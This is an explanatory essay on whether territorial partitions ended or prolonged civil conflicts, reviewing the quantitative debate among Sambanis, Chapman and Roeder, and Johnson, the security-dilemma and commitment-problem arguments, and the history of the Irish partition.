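# Whether territorial partitions ended conflicts or prolonged them

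## What partition is and how its success is judged

Partition is the division of one state's or colony's territory between two or more separate governments. Britain partitioned Ireland in the early 1920s and India in 1947. Bangladesh split from Pakistan in 1971 and Eritrea from Ethiopia in 1993, and since 1974 Cyprus has had one government in the south and another in the north. In each case the groups on either side of the line had fought over a common state, or looked likely to. Advocates argue that groups that cannot live safely together will stop fighting once each has its own territory. Critics reply that fighting often continues across the new border, or starts again among minorities left on the wrong side of it.

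According to Johnson's *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War* (2010), policymakers largely dropped partition after what they saw as failures in India and Palestine, but scholars took it up again in the 1990s as a way to stop ethnic killing. Some analysts urged it for Iraq in 2006 and 2007. The debate continues, and Johnson ends *Partition and Peace in Civil Wars* (2022) by asking whether partition would help in Iraq, the Donbas region of Ukraine, Afghanistan, Sudan and Kosovo.

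Statistical studies have not settled whether partition works better than other outcomes. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, compared 125 civil wars fought since 1944 and concluded that partition did no better than other outcomes at preventing another war. Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, reworked his data and concluded that partition into recognised states did better than any alternative. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009), in *What's in a Line?*, re-examined that result and judged it fragile. They were all studying nearly the same wars, but they disagreed about which settlements were partitions and what counted as failure. Partitions are also so few that one case can change a result.

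The question also interests some people who think about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Some of them propose giving groups with different values separate shares of the resources such AI would make available, so that the groups need not agree on a common future. Partitions are among the few cases in which rivals have tried living with separate shares.

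### Four settlements

After a war over statehood, two authorities claim the same territory and population. Chapman and Roeder sort the possible settlements by how many decisions about that territory the original state's government still makes.

A *de jure partition* turns the territory into a new state with international recognition, as happened with Bangladesh. In a *de facto partition*, a separate government holds the territory and keeps the old one out, but lacks general recognition. Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises, has been in this position for decades. *Autonomy* gives a region its own government but keeps it inside the old borders and under the authority of the common state, as in southern Sudan in 1972. In a *unitary state*, one government rules both sides, and the former rebels have no separate government. Nigeria after the defeat of Biafra in 1970 is an example, though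 "unitary" is used more loosely here than in constitutional law. Nigeria was formally a federation, but its rulers had divided the breakaway region into three states.

Only the de jure and de facto forms divide territory between separate governments, so autonomy is an alternative to partition, not a mild version of it. Chapman and Roeder complain, however, that international-relations scholars often call autonomy partition too. Chaim Kaufmann, the best-known advocate of partition, at one point used the word more narrowly, only for separations that both sides agree to or that a stronger outsider imposes. He called new states that rebels create on their own secessions. Sambanis rejected that distinction, partly because it would exclude Cyprus, which Kaufmann himself had listed, and because policymakers draw the same lessons from partitions and secessions.

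It is harder to decide whether to group de jure and de facto partitions together. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl see little reason to separate them, since an unrecognised government can run a territory, and face rebellions in it, much as a recognised one does. Chapman and Roeder think recognition matters greatly, because without it the original government maintains its claim to the territory and every practical dispute becomes a dispute about sovereignty. Cases can also change category. East Timor, a de facto partition on Chapman and Roeder's list, became de jure after a transition. They count a state as recognised if it has diplomatic relations with at least one permanent member of the UN Security Council. By that test Kosovo, which they list as de facto from 1999, became de jure in 2008.

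### Moving a border and moving people

Partition changes who governs a territory, while population transfer moves people so that each side of a line becomes more uniform. Transfer is usually forced and often accompanies partition, but either can occur without the other.

A single partition can separate populations to very different degrees, as India's did. According to VoxDev's *Drawing the line*, Muslims had fallen to an insignificant share of the population in Indian Punjab by 1951, and so had Hindus and Sikhs in West Pakistan. In the east, where the same settlement drew another border, minorities shrank much less. Populations can also be separated without a partition. In Iraq in 2006, militias were driving Sunni and Shiite families out of mixed areas, but nobody had created a new state for either group.

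Scholars have not always distinguished partition from population transfer. In 2000, Sambanis defined partition as an outcome involving both a border adjustment and demographic change. In a later article, he and Schulhofer-Wohl dropped population transfer from the definition, which makes it possible to ask whether the border or the removal of people accounts for any peace that follows.

Both articles leave out peaceful partitions such as the division of Czechoslovakia in 1993. Sambanis excludes them because he studies whether war comes back, which is only possible where there has already been a war. He compares this to testing a medical treatment only on people who have the illness. The restriction makes sense for that purpose, but such studies cannot show how partition would affect groups that have never fought.

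### What counts as failure

Most of this research uses recurrence, a return to war after a war has ended, to judge whether a partition succeeded. Checking for recurrence involves several decisions, and each can change the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a new war must involve the same parties to count as a recurrence. Barbara Walter, who studies how civil wars end, counted a recurrence only when the same parties went back to war over the same issues, and found 14. Even this rule requires judgement, since she treated the Rwandan war of 1990 as a recurrence of one fought almost thirty years earlier under different leaders. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also count a war between new groups if it breaks out soon after the old one, because the old war or its settlement probably helped cause it. For example, a war began in the Pakistani province of Baluchistan in 1973, two years after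 Pakistan lost Bangladesh. They think the loss may have sharpened both the Baluch demands and the army's response, though most lists treat the two conflicts as unrelated.

If a partition produces two states and completely separates the warring groups, any later war between those groups is a war between states, not a civil war. Counting only civil wars would make it impossible to judge such a partition a failure, and would leave out the bloody war that Eritrea and Ethiopia fought from 1998 to 2000. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl therefore include wars between successor states, meaning all the states on the territory of the divided one, and it is hard to see how a fair test could exclude them.

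How much violence counts as renewed conflict matters at least as much. Sambanis counted a conflict as a civil war only if it killed more than a thousand people in total, while Johnson counts renewed deadly conflict from 25 deaths in a year. Two years on, war had resumed or had never stopped in 32 of the 125 cases Sambanis examined, about a quarter. When he included violence short of war, the figure rose to 66, more than half.

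Finally, researchers must decide how long after a partition to look for renewed violence. Chapman and Roeder chose two years, to keep unrelated shocks from affecting the results. Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, used at least five, and counted both war and low-level violence. A short window misses disputes that take time to turn into wars, while a long one lets in more causes unrelated to the settlement and can distort the sample. Sambanis found that war had returned after 5 of 21 partitions at two years, and after 5 of 11 at ten years. The higher rate at ten years is at least partly a result of which cases were included. Only nine of the 21 partitions followed wars that had been over for ten years when he wrote, so the group of eleven must include some recent partitions that had already failed, while recent ones still at peace were left out.

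These choices help in reading the most striking numbers in the debate. Chapman and Roeder report how often violence of any level resumed within two years under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Violence resumed within two years |
|---|---|
| De jure partition | 14% |
| De facto partition | 50% |
| Unitary state | 63% |
| Autonomy | 67% |

The failure rate for de jure partition is based on seven cases, one of which failed, so a second failure would have doubled it. Eritrea counts as one of the six successes because its war with Ethiopia began too late to be included.

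Measuring only whether war recurs also leaves out much that people care about. Chapman and Roeder looked at whether democracy followed as well as peace. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl set aside the question of democracy, but they point out that forced population transfer causes suffering that a count of later wars does not capture. A partition could meet every criterion above and still have caused more deaths than it prevented.

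### One partition, several verdicts

Whether the partition of India and Pakistan counts as a success depends heavily on how success is measured. Sambanis dates the civil war surrounding it to 1946–48 and measures what came after.

| What counts as failure | Verdict on the partition of India |
|---|---|
| War or low-level violence two years after 1948 | Success: Sambanis records neither |
| War between India and Pakistan within twenty years | Failure: they fought in 1965 |
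| A new war of secession inside either state | Failure: Bangladesh broke away in 1971 |
| Low-level violence decades later | Failure: by 2009 an insurgency in Kashmir had lasted about twenty years |

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count three wars between the two countries from 1947 to 2009, but the same partition appears as a success in the two-year statistics.

How a partition is judged also depends on the date from which violence is counted. Sambanis dates the war in India to 1946–48, so he counts the killing that accompanied partition in 1947 as part of the conflict that partition ended. Someone who measured violence from the day of independence would count it against partition. Sambanis concedes that some of the violence he recorded before the partitions of India and Cyprus may have resulted from them.

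The Bangladesh war is hard to classify for a different reason. It was fought between the two halves of Pakistan, so it is little evidence about the 1947 settlement under a rule that counts only wars between the original parties. It is a serious failure of that settlement if any new war counts, because the settlement had created a state in two pieces with India in between. The war ended in another partition, which Chapman and Roeder list among their successes.

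These verdicts are all valid because they suit different purposes. A mediator trying to stop a massacre this year has good reason to focus on the next two years, while someone designing a border to last for generations has good reason to look further ahead. People go wrong when they cite a short-term result as evidence about the long term, or the reverse.

### Compared with what?

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure success, renewed violence within five years of a partition would not show that partition was the wrong choice, because civil wars often resume whatever the settlement. Johnson puts the chance of renewed deadly conflict within five years of peace at over 50 percent, so a partition with even odds of failing would be doing about as well as the average settlement. A partition should instead be compared with what would have happened in the same place without it.

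Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare partitioned countries with others. But partition does not happen at random. Sambanis found it more likely after ethnic or religious wars than after ideological ones, after wars with a higher human toll, and after a rebel victory or an informal truce. Chapman and Roeder found that all seven de jure partitions in their study followed wars in countries with little democracy. The typical death toll, converted from the logarithms they report, was roughly a million before a de jure partition and roughly a hundred thousand before a return to a unitary state. Peacekeepers were present after 71 percent of the de jure partitions and 33 percent of the unitary settlements.

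These differences bias a simple comparison in both directions. Sambanis found that more destructive wars were more likely to resume, so partition may look worse than it is because it was tried on the hardest cases. But some of the peace credited to partition may be due to peacekeepers. Rebel strength may also confound the comparison. Rebels strong enough to win a territory can probably defend it, and that may deter a new attack whether or not anyone recognises a border.

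The standard remedy is to use a regression to adjust for deaths, income and other known differences, or to match each partition with wars that resembled it on those measures but ended in another way. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl did both. Their matching was rough because their stricter list had only a dozen partitions and they could not find close counterparts for all of them. Matching also works only if researchers have measured every important difference.

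One technique for dealing with unmeasured differences needs an "instrument", a factor that makes partition more likely and affects later peace only through partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl do not believe anyone can find one, and they say that neither they nor anyone before them has identified the precise causal effect of partition.

Case histories have the same problem. Advocates of partition can fairly point out that Cyprus has had no further war since 1974. But the new line came with the forced separation of Greeks and Turks and a Turkish army much larger than the Cypriot National Guard. All three have been in place ever since, so it is impossible to tell from Cyprus alone which of them kept the peace.

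## Why separating groups might bring peace

Advocates of partition disagree about which part of a settlement like the one in Cyprus keeps the peace. Kaufmann (1996), in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, based his case on separating the two peoples. Bargaining theorists focus more on which side keeps its weapons. Chapman and Roeder stress general international recognition, which Northern Cyprus lacks. Kaufmann's remedy can mean moving large numbers of people out of their homes, while Chapman and Roeder's requires only a recognised border.

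### The ethnic security dilemma

Kaufmann built on the work of Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, Posen (1993) applied an idea that scholars had used to explain rivalry between states to groups inside a collapsing state, with the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia in mind. While a central government functions, people who feel threatened by their neighbours can turn to the police. Once it collapses, each group has to protect itself and judge how dangerous its neighbours are and whether the danger is growing.

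Suppose one group forms a militia purely to guard its own villages. Its neighbours see armed men and cannot tell what they intend, so they form a militia too, which leaves the first group less safe than before. This problem, called the security dilemma, can arise even when neither group wants anything the other has. Leaders may know that their militia will alarm the neighbours and still not dare to go without one.

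The security dilemma is worst when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. Posen argued that the collapse of a multi-ethnic state tends to produce both conditions.

Preparations are hard to interpret because the new groups have few heavy weapons. Their strength depends mostly on how many people they can mobilise and how committed those people are, so anything that builds solidarity, including patriotic history lessons, also makes the group a more dangerous enemy. People guess at another group's intentions from what it did the last time nobody was restraining it. For Serbs and Croats that was the Second World War, when nearly 500,000 Serbs and some 200,000 Croats died, by the figures Posen uses. Families had passed down their own versions of these events, which communist historians had done little to correct, and politicians seeking votes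 in 1990 had a strong incentive to emphasise them.

Whether attacking is easier than defending depends largely on where each group lives. Where members of one group live in small pockets surrounded by another, the pockets are open to siege and hard to defend. Many of the Serbs in Croatia lived like this, and Serbia could protect them only by sending an army across Croatian territory. The surrounding population may also see the people in such a pocket as a fifth column and want to expel them. Even a few dozen gunmen can frighten the other side's civilians into leaving, though they cannot guard every village where their own people live. Both sides in mixed territory therefore know that striking first can be the easiest way to become safer.

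Posen suggested that, rather than separate the groups, outsiders help them discuss their competing histories, warn new governments that they will get no sympathy if they abuse a minority and end up in a war, and in some cases arm the weaker side. If that failed, he thought peace would usually require large numbers of foreign troops for a very long time. He also did not think every mixed population was in danger. About 12 million Russians lived in Ukraine, but many lived close together and near the Russian border, so Russia had little need to rush to their defence.

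### From the dilemma to separation

Kaufmann drew a much more drastic conclusion from his claim that war hardens ethnic identities. In peacetime, people may vote, trade and marry across ethnic lines. Once the killing starts, he argued, stories of atrocities spread, and people find that the other side treats them as enemies whatever their politics. They can no longer stay neutral, politicians who appeal to both groups lose support, and each group mobilises as a whole.

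Once identities are fixed in this way, mixed settlement keeps the war going, because each side has its own people to rescue and the other side's people to drive out. Power sharing, which guarantees rival groups a part in governing a common state, leaves everyone where they were. Kaufmann wrote, in a passage quoted by Sambanis, that such remedies "do nothing to dampen the security dilemma". He thought the war could end only when the groups lived in separate, defensible and mostly homogeneous regions. Neither side would then have people to rescue or drive out, and an attacker would face a defended front instead of unarmed civilians.

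Kaufmann held that partition does nothing to reduce killing unless it separates the groups, and that separate enclaves can bring peace even if they never become sovereign states. By 2006, according to Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, he had come to think that legal sovereignty was needed too. He wanted foreign governments to protect people while they moved and to stop trying to put multi-ethnic states back together after such wars.

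Kaufmann (1998), in *When All Else Fails*, recommended separation only for the most extreme ethnic conflicts, in which violence and mutual threats had become so severe that massive killing was all but guaranteed. He considered it the lesser of two evils in those cases. The theory gives no reason to separate groups that merely dislike or distrust each other. It also requires someone to recognise an extreme case in time, which is difficult, and Sambanis complained that partition theorists had never produced criteria that anyone could apply consistently. A rule of separating groups only after mass violence could also reward leaders who start it, and Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, worried about the incentives that partition creates elsewhere.

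Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl dispute Kaufmann's claim that identity works differently in ethnic wars. His argument depends on this difference, which he thought existed because fighters can easily tell who belongs to which ethnic group. But in most civil wars, they reply, killers choose their victims using local knowledge of who supports whom. During the Greek civil war, which was not an ethnic conflict, villagers knew each other's loyalties so well that changing sides was not feasible. If people's reputations can make it just as hard to change sides in a political war, Kaufmann's argument should apply there too, and advocates of separation have to explain why only ethnic groups need it.

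The claim about geography is also imprecise. People are probably safer in a large, compact district of their own group than on a mixed street, even if the country is equally diverse in both cases. But partition theorists have not specified how small a residual minority (the members of one warring group who remain on the other's side of the line) must be before the security dilemma disappears. This makes the theory hard to test, because whenever war returns after a partition, its defenders can say that the separation was incomplete.

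Kaufmann's followers also tend to leave out Posen's view that a vulnerable minority might be fairly safe if a powerful state of its own people stood nearby, ready to rescue it. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think this explains Cyprus better than the degree of mixing does. After Turkey threatened to invade in 1964, violence between Greeks and Turks largely stopped, apart from a relapse in 1967, even though the two communities were far from fully separated. The war of 1974 began with a coup by officers from Greece, and Turkey responded by invading. *Transborder Ethnic Kin and Civil War* cites a series of later studies showing that influences from across a state's borders help cause civil wars.

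Fear may not be the main problem. Sambanis points out that some leaders want land or power, and that Robert Jervis, the leading theorist of the security dilemma, accepts that most civil conflicts involve such predatory motives as well as fear. Separation can reassure a frightened group, but it gives an ambitious leader no reason to stop fighting. A political scientist who developed his own version of the ethnic security dilemma at about the same time as Posen wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that groups fear whoever controls the state more than they fear neighboring groups. If he is right, a common government that no group can capture might reassure everyone, and partition could make things worse for a minority left in a new state that its rivals control.

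Even a complete separation may not bring lasting peace, because people who no longer face a common enemy can divide along other lines. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl list possible conflicts over who governs the new state, over regions that want to leave it, and, in the state left behind, over who is to blame for the lost territory. Some conflicts arise far from the original dispute. For example, Bengali refugees from what became East Pakistan settled in the Indian state of Tripura in such numbers that their arrival set off an insurgency there.

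Once the separated groups each have their own army, Kaufmann's solution depends on defence being easier than attack along the new line. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects this way of thinking about the security dilemma, at least for great powers. He argues that they are always subject to it and almost always respond by competing for the means to security. If the same were true of small new states, separation would end the raids on villages but leave the two sides in an arms race.

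### The commitment problem

Separation can also be defended without claims about ethnic hatred or atrocity stories. According to *When Will We Part with Partition Theory?*, a critique of partition theory, its supporters believe that warring sides will disarm only once they are safely apart. One reason could be a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

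In an invented example, a majority and an armed minority dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. The minority would have a 40 percent chance of winning. War is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the minority and 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the majority. These add up to only 80 because fighting destroys 20, so a deal can leave both sides better off. Neither side would gain by fighting if the minority got anything from 30 to 50. If it got 35 and the majority got 65, for example, both would have more than they could expect from war.

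Now suppose the deal requires the minority to disarm and rejoin a common state. Its chance of winning a war would then drop to 10 percent, making war worth nothing to it and 80 to the majority. The majority would gain by breaking an agreement that leaves it only 65, and it might not even have to fight, since the minority would accept almost any offer. The minority can foresee that once it disarms, it cannot count on keeping more than 20, whatever the majority promises. Fighting now is worth 30, so it fights, although both sides would be better off if the majority could credibly promise it 35.

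A border can solve this problem if it lets the minority keep its weapons. The minority's chance of winning a war then stays at 40 percent, and war remains worth 30 to the minority and 50 to the majority. Any split that gives the minority between 30 and 50 is therefore better for both sides than war, next year as well as today.

| Situation | Minority's chance of winning | War is worth to the minority | War is worth to the majority | Minority shares that prevent war |
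|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority keeps its arms | 40% | 30 | 50 | 30 to 50 |
| Minority disarms in a common state | 10% | 0 | 80 | 0 to 20 |
| Border makes the minority stronger | 60% | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |

The two sides in the example need not be ethnic groups. They could be parties or social classes, and this is the point Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl stress most against partition theorists. Any minority that relies on a majority's government for protection has reason to worry, and if a border solves that problem for ethnic groups, it should solve it for others. The two scholars mention China and Taiwan as a division after a non-ethnic war that has held up fairly well.

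Nobody in the example has had to move, either. The minority's own army protects it from behind a defensible line, and some of its members could live on the other side without changing the calculation. The commitment problem is therefore an argument for separate armed forces, but justifying population transfer also requires Posen's argument about stranded villages.

An outside guarantee could also solve the problem without a border. After the minority disarms, the majority gains 15 by breaking the deal, because it gets 80 instead of 65. If an outside power could reliably impose an additional loss of more than 15 on the majority for attacking, the promise of 35 would become credible and the country could stay whole. According to Sambanis, Barbara Walter found that negotiated settlements of civil wars hold only when outsiders guarantee their security, and that such guarantees are hard to make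 believable. Sambanis adds that partition has the same weakness, because a predatory government can also attack across a new border. He thinks only robust outside guarantees can credibly prevent this.

In the same example, a border could instead lead to war. Suppose it would make the minority stronger by letting it import weapons, collect taxes and find allies. The minority's chance of winning would rise to 60 percent, and the value of war to the majority would fall from 50 to 30. The minority would then settle for no less than 50, leaving the majority with between 30 and 50. The majority can get 50 by fighting now, so it has reason to attack before the border is in place. The minority cannot dissuade it by promising not to demand more later, because nothing would hold the minority to its word.

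Posen describes something close to this in Yugoslavia. Serbs outnumbered Croats by almost two to one, and in October 1990 the Yugoslav army began impounding the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces, which gave the Serbian side a large military lead. But Croatia was slightly richer and better at finding allies, and its army was likely to grow once other countries recognised it, so Serbia would face a stronger opponent if it waited. The Croats expected an attack and feared for their leaders' lives, so they also thought it was too dangerous to wait, although more time to prepare would have helped them.

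The arithmetic suggests that partition is safest when it preserves an existing balance of power and most dangerous when it creates a new one. Sambanis, a critic of partition, similarly suggests that outsiders could stabilise a peace by preserving the military balance at the war's end. Johnson concludes in his 2022 book that partition is unlikely to end an ongoing war but can make a later return to war less likely, provided it separates both civilians and armed forces.

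### Chapman and Roeder's institutional model

Chapman and Roeder think that scholars who concentrate on armies and geography miss much of what happens after a war. Politicians go on bargaining, and the settlement determines what they bargain about and how they can put pressure on each other. Their model compares the four settlements (de jure partition, de facto partition, autonomy and a unitary state) on four factors:

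- *identities*: whether the two sides still hold incompatible ideas of which nation the disputed people and land belong to;
- *motives*: how many ordinary disagreements turn into a fight over who has the right to decide;
- *means*: what each side can do to coerce the other, short of war as well as by war;
- *opportunities*: whether either side expects to gain by escalating.

Each settlement's score is the simple average of its ranks on the factors, where 1 is the most likely to bring renewed conflict and 4 is the least likely.

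| Factor | De jure partition | De facto partition | Unitary state | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Motives | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Means | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Opportunities | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3.875 | 2.625 | 2.375 | 1.125 |

These are judgements about how institutions ought to work, and there is no reason to give the four factors equal weight. The weights don't affect the main conclusion, though. De jure partition comes first or ties for first on every factor, and autonomy comes last or ties for last, so different weights could only change the order of the middle two. A critic therefore has to dispute the rankings themselves, as Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl do factor by factor.

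The argument about motives is the main explanation for why autonomy does so badly. An autonomous region and the central government still have to settle many things together, such as taxes and economic reform, and each of these can become an argument about the region's rights. Chapman and Roeder saw this in the last years of the Soviet Union, when disputes over economic policy turned into contests between Moscow and the republics and ended in deadlock. A unitary state has as many joint decisions to make, but its citizens can also take sides as workers or farmers instead of as members of rival nations. After a de jure partition, the two sides have much less to decide together. A de facto partition reduces the number of joint decisions only a little. Georgia and Abkhazia, for example, could not discuss the property of Georgians in Abkhazia, or even communications networks, without arguing about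 whether Abkhazia was a state.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl answer that recognition does not make a state independent in practice. A new landlocked country may depend on its neighbour for nearly everything, while an unrecognised region with ports and good roads may manage quite well alone. Geography can matter more than legal status here, but the model does not include it.

Chapman and Roeder argue that partition removes many of the means of escalating a conflict. Conflicts often grow by small, easy steps, and within a common state one side can organise protests in the other's capital, hold back tax revenue or block decisions. After partition most of these options disappear, and those that remain, such as a blockade or an invasion, take far more resources and are easy to recognise as a serious escalation. When the Soviet Union broke up, Moscow found it much harder to stage demonstrations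 in Tbilisi or Vilnius, and the Georgians and Lithuanians could no longer paralyse decisions in Moscow. The weakness of this argument is that governments have always had easy ways to make trouble abroad. They pay opposition groups and encourage unrest in neighbouring countries, as Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out, and a recognised border does not stop them.

Chapman and Roeder's argument about opportunities starts from the claim that violent escalation is most likely when the two sides are about equally strong, because each can then persuade itself that it would win. Yet they count it in partition's favour that it makes the sides more equal. These claims are compatible only if the border makes defence easier than attack, so that neither side expects an invasion to succeed. They think partition produces more visible defences, but they concede that so much institutional change also creates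 uncertainty about who would win. A de facto partition leaves the front line where the fighting stopped, so it adds fewer defences but also less uncertainty, and they rank it equal to partition. A unitary state does poorly because it makes former rebels a minority asked to hand in its weapons, which gives them reason to fight again while they still can.

Much therefore depends on whether recognition makes a border easier to defend, and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl make the stronger case on this point. Israel's seizure of the Golan Heights from Syria improved its defensive position because the heights are high ground. Syria's position would improve for the same reason if it regained them, whether or not the border was recognised. In Cyprus, the recognised government in the south tried to acquire Russian anti-aircraft missiles in 1997, but the unrecognised north thwarted the plan because it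 had the Turkish army's support. Terrain and allies determined which side was stronger in both places. Recognition may help a new state buy weapons and find allies, but it does not guarantee either.

### Do states give up their claims to lost territory?

The model's most distinctive prediction concerns the remaining factor, identity. Chapman and Roeder expect partition to strengthen the new state's national identity, and people in the rump state (what is left of the original) to lose their attachment to the lost territory. Autonomy and de facto partition make the clash of identities worse, because local leaders can use schools and monuments to build a separate nation while the old government keeps its claim to the territory. In a unitary state, separatist feeling gets little institutional support and tends to fade, though slowly.

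Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl see no reason why a nationalist government would give up its claim just because another identity had taken hold in the lost territory. The loss might make the government more determined to retake the land. They also object that identities change over decades, so a new identity could hardly explain why peace survives the first two years after a war, the period Chapman and Roeder mainly studied.

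Later events have undercut Chapman and Roeder's main example. They wrote in 2007 that after 1991 growing numbers of Russian officials had abandoned any claim to sovereignty over the former Soviet republics. They reported that support in the presidential administration and the Duma for claims on places such as Crimea had "declined rapidly" after a brief interest in irredentism, the claim that land across a border belongs to one's own nation. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

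Chapman and Roeder claimed that such conflicts fade more often under partition than under the alternatives, and one case cannot refute that. Perhaps Russia would have fought over Crimea sooner if Ukraine had been an autonomous region or an unrecognised state. But Ukraine should have been a favourable case for the theory, because it had wide recognition, including Russia's, and no civil war between Russians and Ukrainians had preceded the break-up. If a territorial claim can return after more than twenty years under those conditions, a decline in official support for it during the first decade is weak evidence that the rump state has given it up. The international climate may also matter. In *The Return of Nationalist Geopolitics*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2026) find that a long trend towards including ethnic groups in government reversed in the early 2010s, after Chapman and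 Roeder wrote, and argue that a weakening liberal international order has undermined inclusive policies.

Posen saw the danger more clearly in 1993, although he too thought that relations between Russia and Ukraine were fairly stable. He doubted that Russian nationalists wanted Crimea to protect the Russians there, who were a clear majority in a place that was easy to defend. He thought they wanted it because they regarded its conquest from the Turks as a great national achievement, and because Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet would let Russia dominate Ukraine's seaborne trade. Neither motive depends on the two groups living intermixed or on fear for stranded kin, so separating Russians from Ukrainians would not have removed either.

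Posen also warned against hurrying Ukraine into giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia probably still had technical control of them, but the risk that Ukraine might seize them gave Russia a reason for restraint, and he expected Russian nationalists to become much more assertive once all the weapons were gone. He thought Western security guarantees were an unlikely substitute. Ukraine gave up the weapons by 1996 in return for assurances about its borders, including one from Russia. Nobody can know whether keeping them would have prevented the war, but Ukraine took much the same risk as the minority that disarms in the example, although it was a recognised state with its own border.

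## Ireland, India and Palestine: lines drawn as Britain withdrew

Kaufmann treats partition as a response to fear between intermingled groups, but some of his critics think the prospect of partition created that fear. Bose, in *The partition evasion*, argues that the communities of the Punjab had lived together more or less peacefully for generations, and that the approach of partition in 1947 turned them against each other. O'Leary (2006), in *Debating Partition*, similarly argues that the threat of a new border made mixed populations dangerous to each other in Northern Ireland in 1920 and Calcutta in 1946.

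Case histories are good evidence of who feared what, and when, because they draw on letters, minutes and dated reports of riots, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without partition. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Partition and Its Discontents* suggests that South Asia's history could have turned out differently and perhaps more peacefully. It could also have turned out worse. One check is to look at colonies that Britain left undivided. Johnson (2020), in *Partitions*, regrets that the essay collection he is reviewing, on Ireland, India and Palestine, has no chapter on them. Britain left Burma undivided in January 1948, for example, and a civil war began there within months.

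According to O'Leary, Kaufmann blames the large-scale killing in Ireland, India and Palestine on the collapse of British authority, not on partition. O'Leary replies that people would have had less to fear if Britain had handed power to one government instead of two. But Burma had one government and still fell into civil war, so a single successor did not guarantee peace. In the other three cases, partition and British withdrawal happened at about the same time, and archival evidence is not enough to fully separate their effects.

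The three partitions also influenced each other. *Drawing the Line, Writing Beyond It*, Dubnov and Robson's introduction to the book Johnson reviewed, describes partition as an idea that British officials developed after the First World War, when they wanted to satisfy demands for self-government without losing their influence. The end of the fighting in Ireland made partition look like a success. In all three places, politicians agreed to divide the territory first and left the exact border until last, but the amount of preparation varied greatly. Ireland's partition followed decades of negotiation, and Palestine had nineteen commissions before 1947, while the man who drew India's new borders had less than six weeks.

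### Ireland

From the 1880s most Irish voters wanted Home Rule, a parliament of their own within the United Kingdom. Most Protestants in the northern province of Ulster opposed it because they expected Catholics to dominate that parliament. In 1913 these unionists, or supporters of the union with Britain, formed a paramilitary force of about 100,000 men, and the next year they smuggled in 25,000 rifles from Germany. Nationalists raised their own force. Ireland therefore had something like a security dilemma years before Parliament enacted partition. Critics can answer that a proposal to exclude part of Ulster from Home Rule had reached Parliament in 1912, and that the unionists armed themselves partly to get such an exclusion.

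The First World War postponed the question. By 1919 nationalists were fighting a guerrilla war for an independent republic, and in 1920 Parliament passed an Act that gave Ireland two parliaments, one in Belfast and one in Dublin. A cabinet committee wanted to put all nine counties of Ulster under Belfast, partly because Protestants and Catholics would then be fairly evenly balanced. Unionist leaders wanted only six counties, where their majority would be larger, and the Act gave them those six. Charles Craig, a unionist member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that unionists would have a majority of three or four in a nine-county parliament of 64 members, and of about ten in a six-county parliament of 52.

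About a third of the people in the new Northern Ireland were Catholics, most of whom did not want to be in it. Catholics outnumbered Protestants in two of the six counties, Tyrone and Fermanagh, and in the city of Derry. Some 70,000 unionists lived in the three Ulster counties that went to the south. O'Leary points out that Catholics made up a larger share of Northern Ireland than Protestants had of undivided Ireland, so partition left the north more mixed than the whole island had been. When the county councils of Tyrone and Fermanagh declared allegiance to the parliament in Dublin, the northern government sent in the police and dissolved the councils.

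According to O'Leary, sectarian violence in the north killed between 232 and 544 people from 1920 to 1922. More than 10,000 people, mostly Catholics, became refugees, and loyalist crowds drove thousands of Catholics from their jobs. O'Leary considers Ireland's partition the least violent of the twentieth century, but even the lower figure is far above the death toll in Ulster before partition.

In December 1921 the Anglo-Irish Treaty made the rest of the island a self-governing dominion under the British Crown, the Irish Free State. Nationalists then fought each other over the treaty in a civil war that killed perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 people. O'Leary's suggestion that there might have been no civil war without partition seems doubtful. As Dubnov and Robson note, debates about the settlement often concerned allegiance to the Crown and the limits on Irish independence. Republicans would have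 had the same objections to an undivided dominion.

Many nationalists also expected the border to change. The treaty provided for a commission to redraw it according to the wishes of the inhabitants, as far as economic and geographic conditions allowed. Lloyd George, the British prime minister, let the Irish negotiators believe that the commission would favour them and assured the unionist leader of the opposite. The commission finally met in 1924. Its British-appointed chairman, Richard Feetham, decided that Northern Ireland had to remain recognisably the same province, and that economic and geographic factors outweighed local wishes when the two conflicted. He treated an unfinished reservoir for Belfast as a reason to keep the existing border in south Down. A newspaper published the commission's draft in 1925, the Free State's commissioner resigned, and the governments suppressed the report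 and kept the existing border.

For more than forty years the partition of Ireland looked like a stable settlement. Political killings were rare, and anyone judging it two or twenty years after the fighting stopped would have called it a success. The Ulster Unionist Party governed Northern Ireland without interruption, helped by gerrymandered local councils and discrimination against Catholics in jobs and housing. In the late 1960s Catholics began a civil rights campaign, which many unionists saw as a cover for Irish republicanism. In August 1969 rioting overwhelmed the police, and loyalists attacked Catholic districts of Belfast. The Irish cabinet considered a military operation to protect northern Catholics, and Britain sent troops. More than 3,500 people died in the three decades of violence that followed, known as the Troubles.

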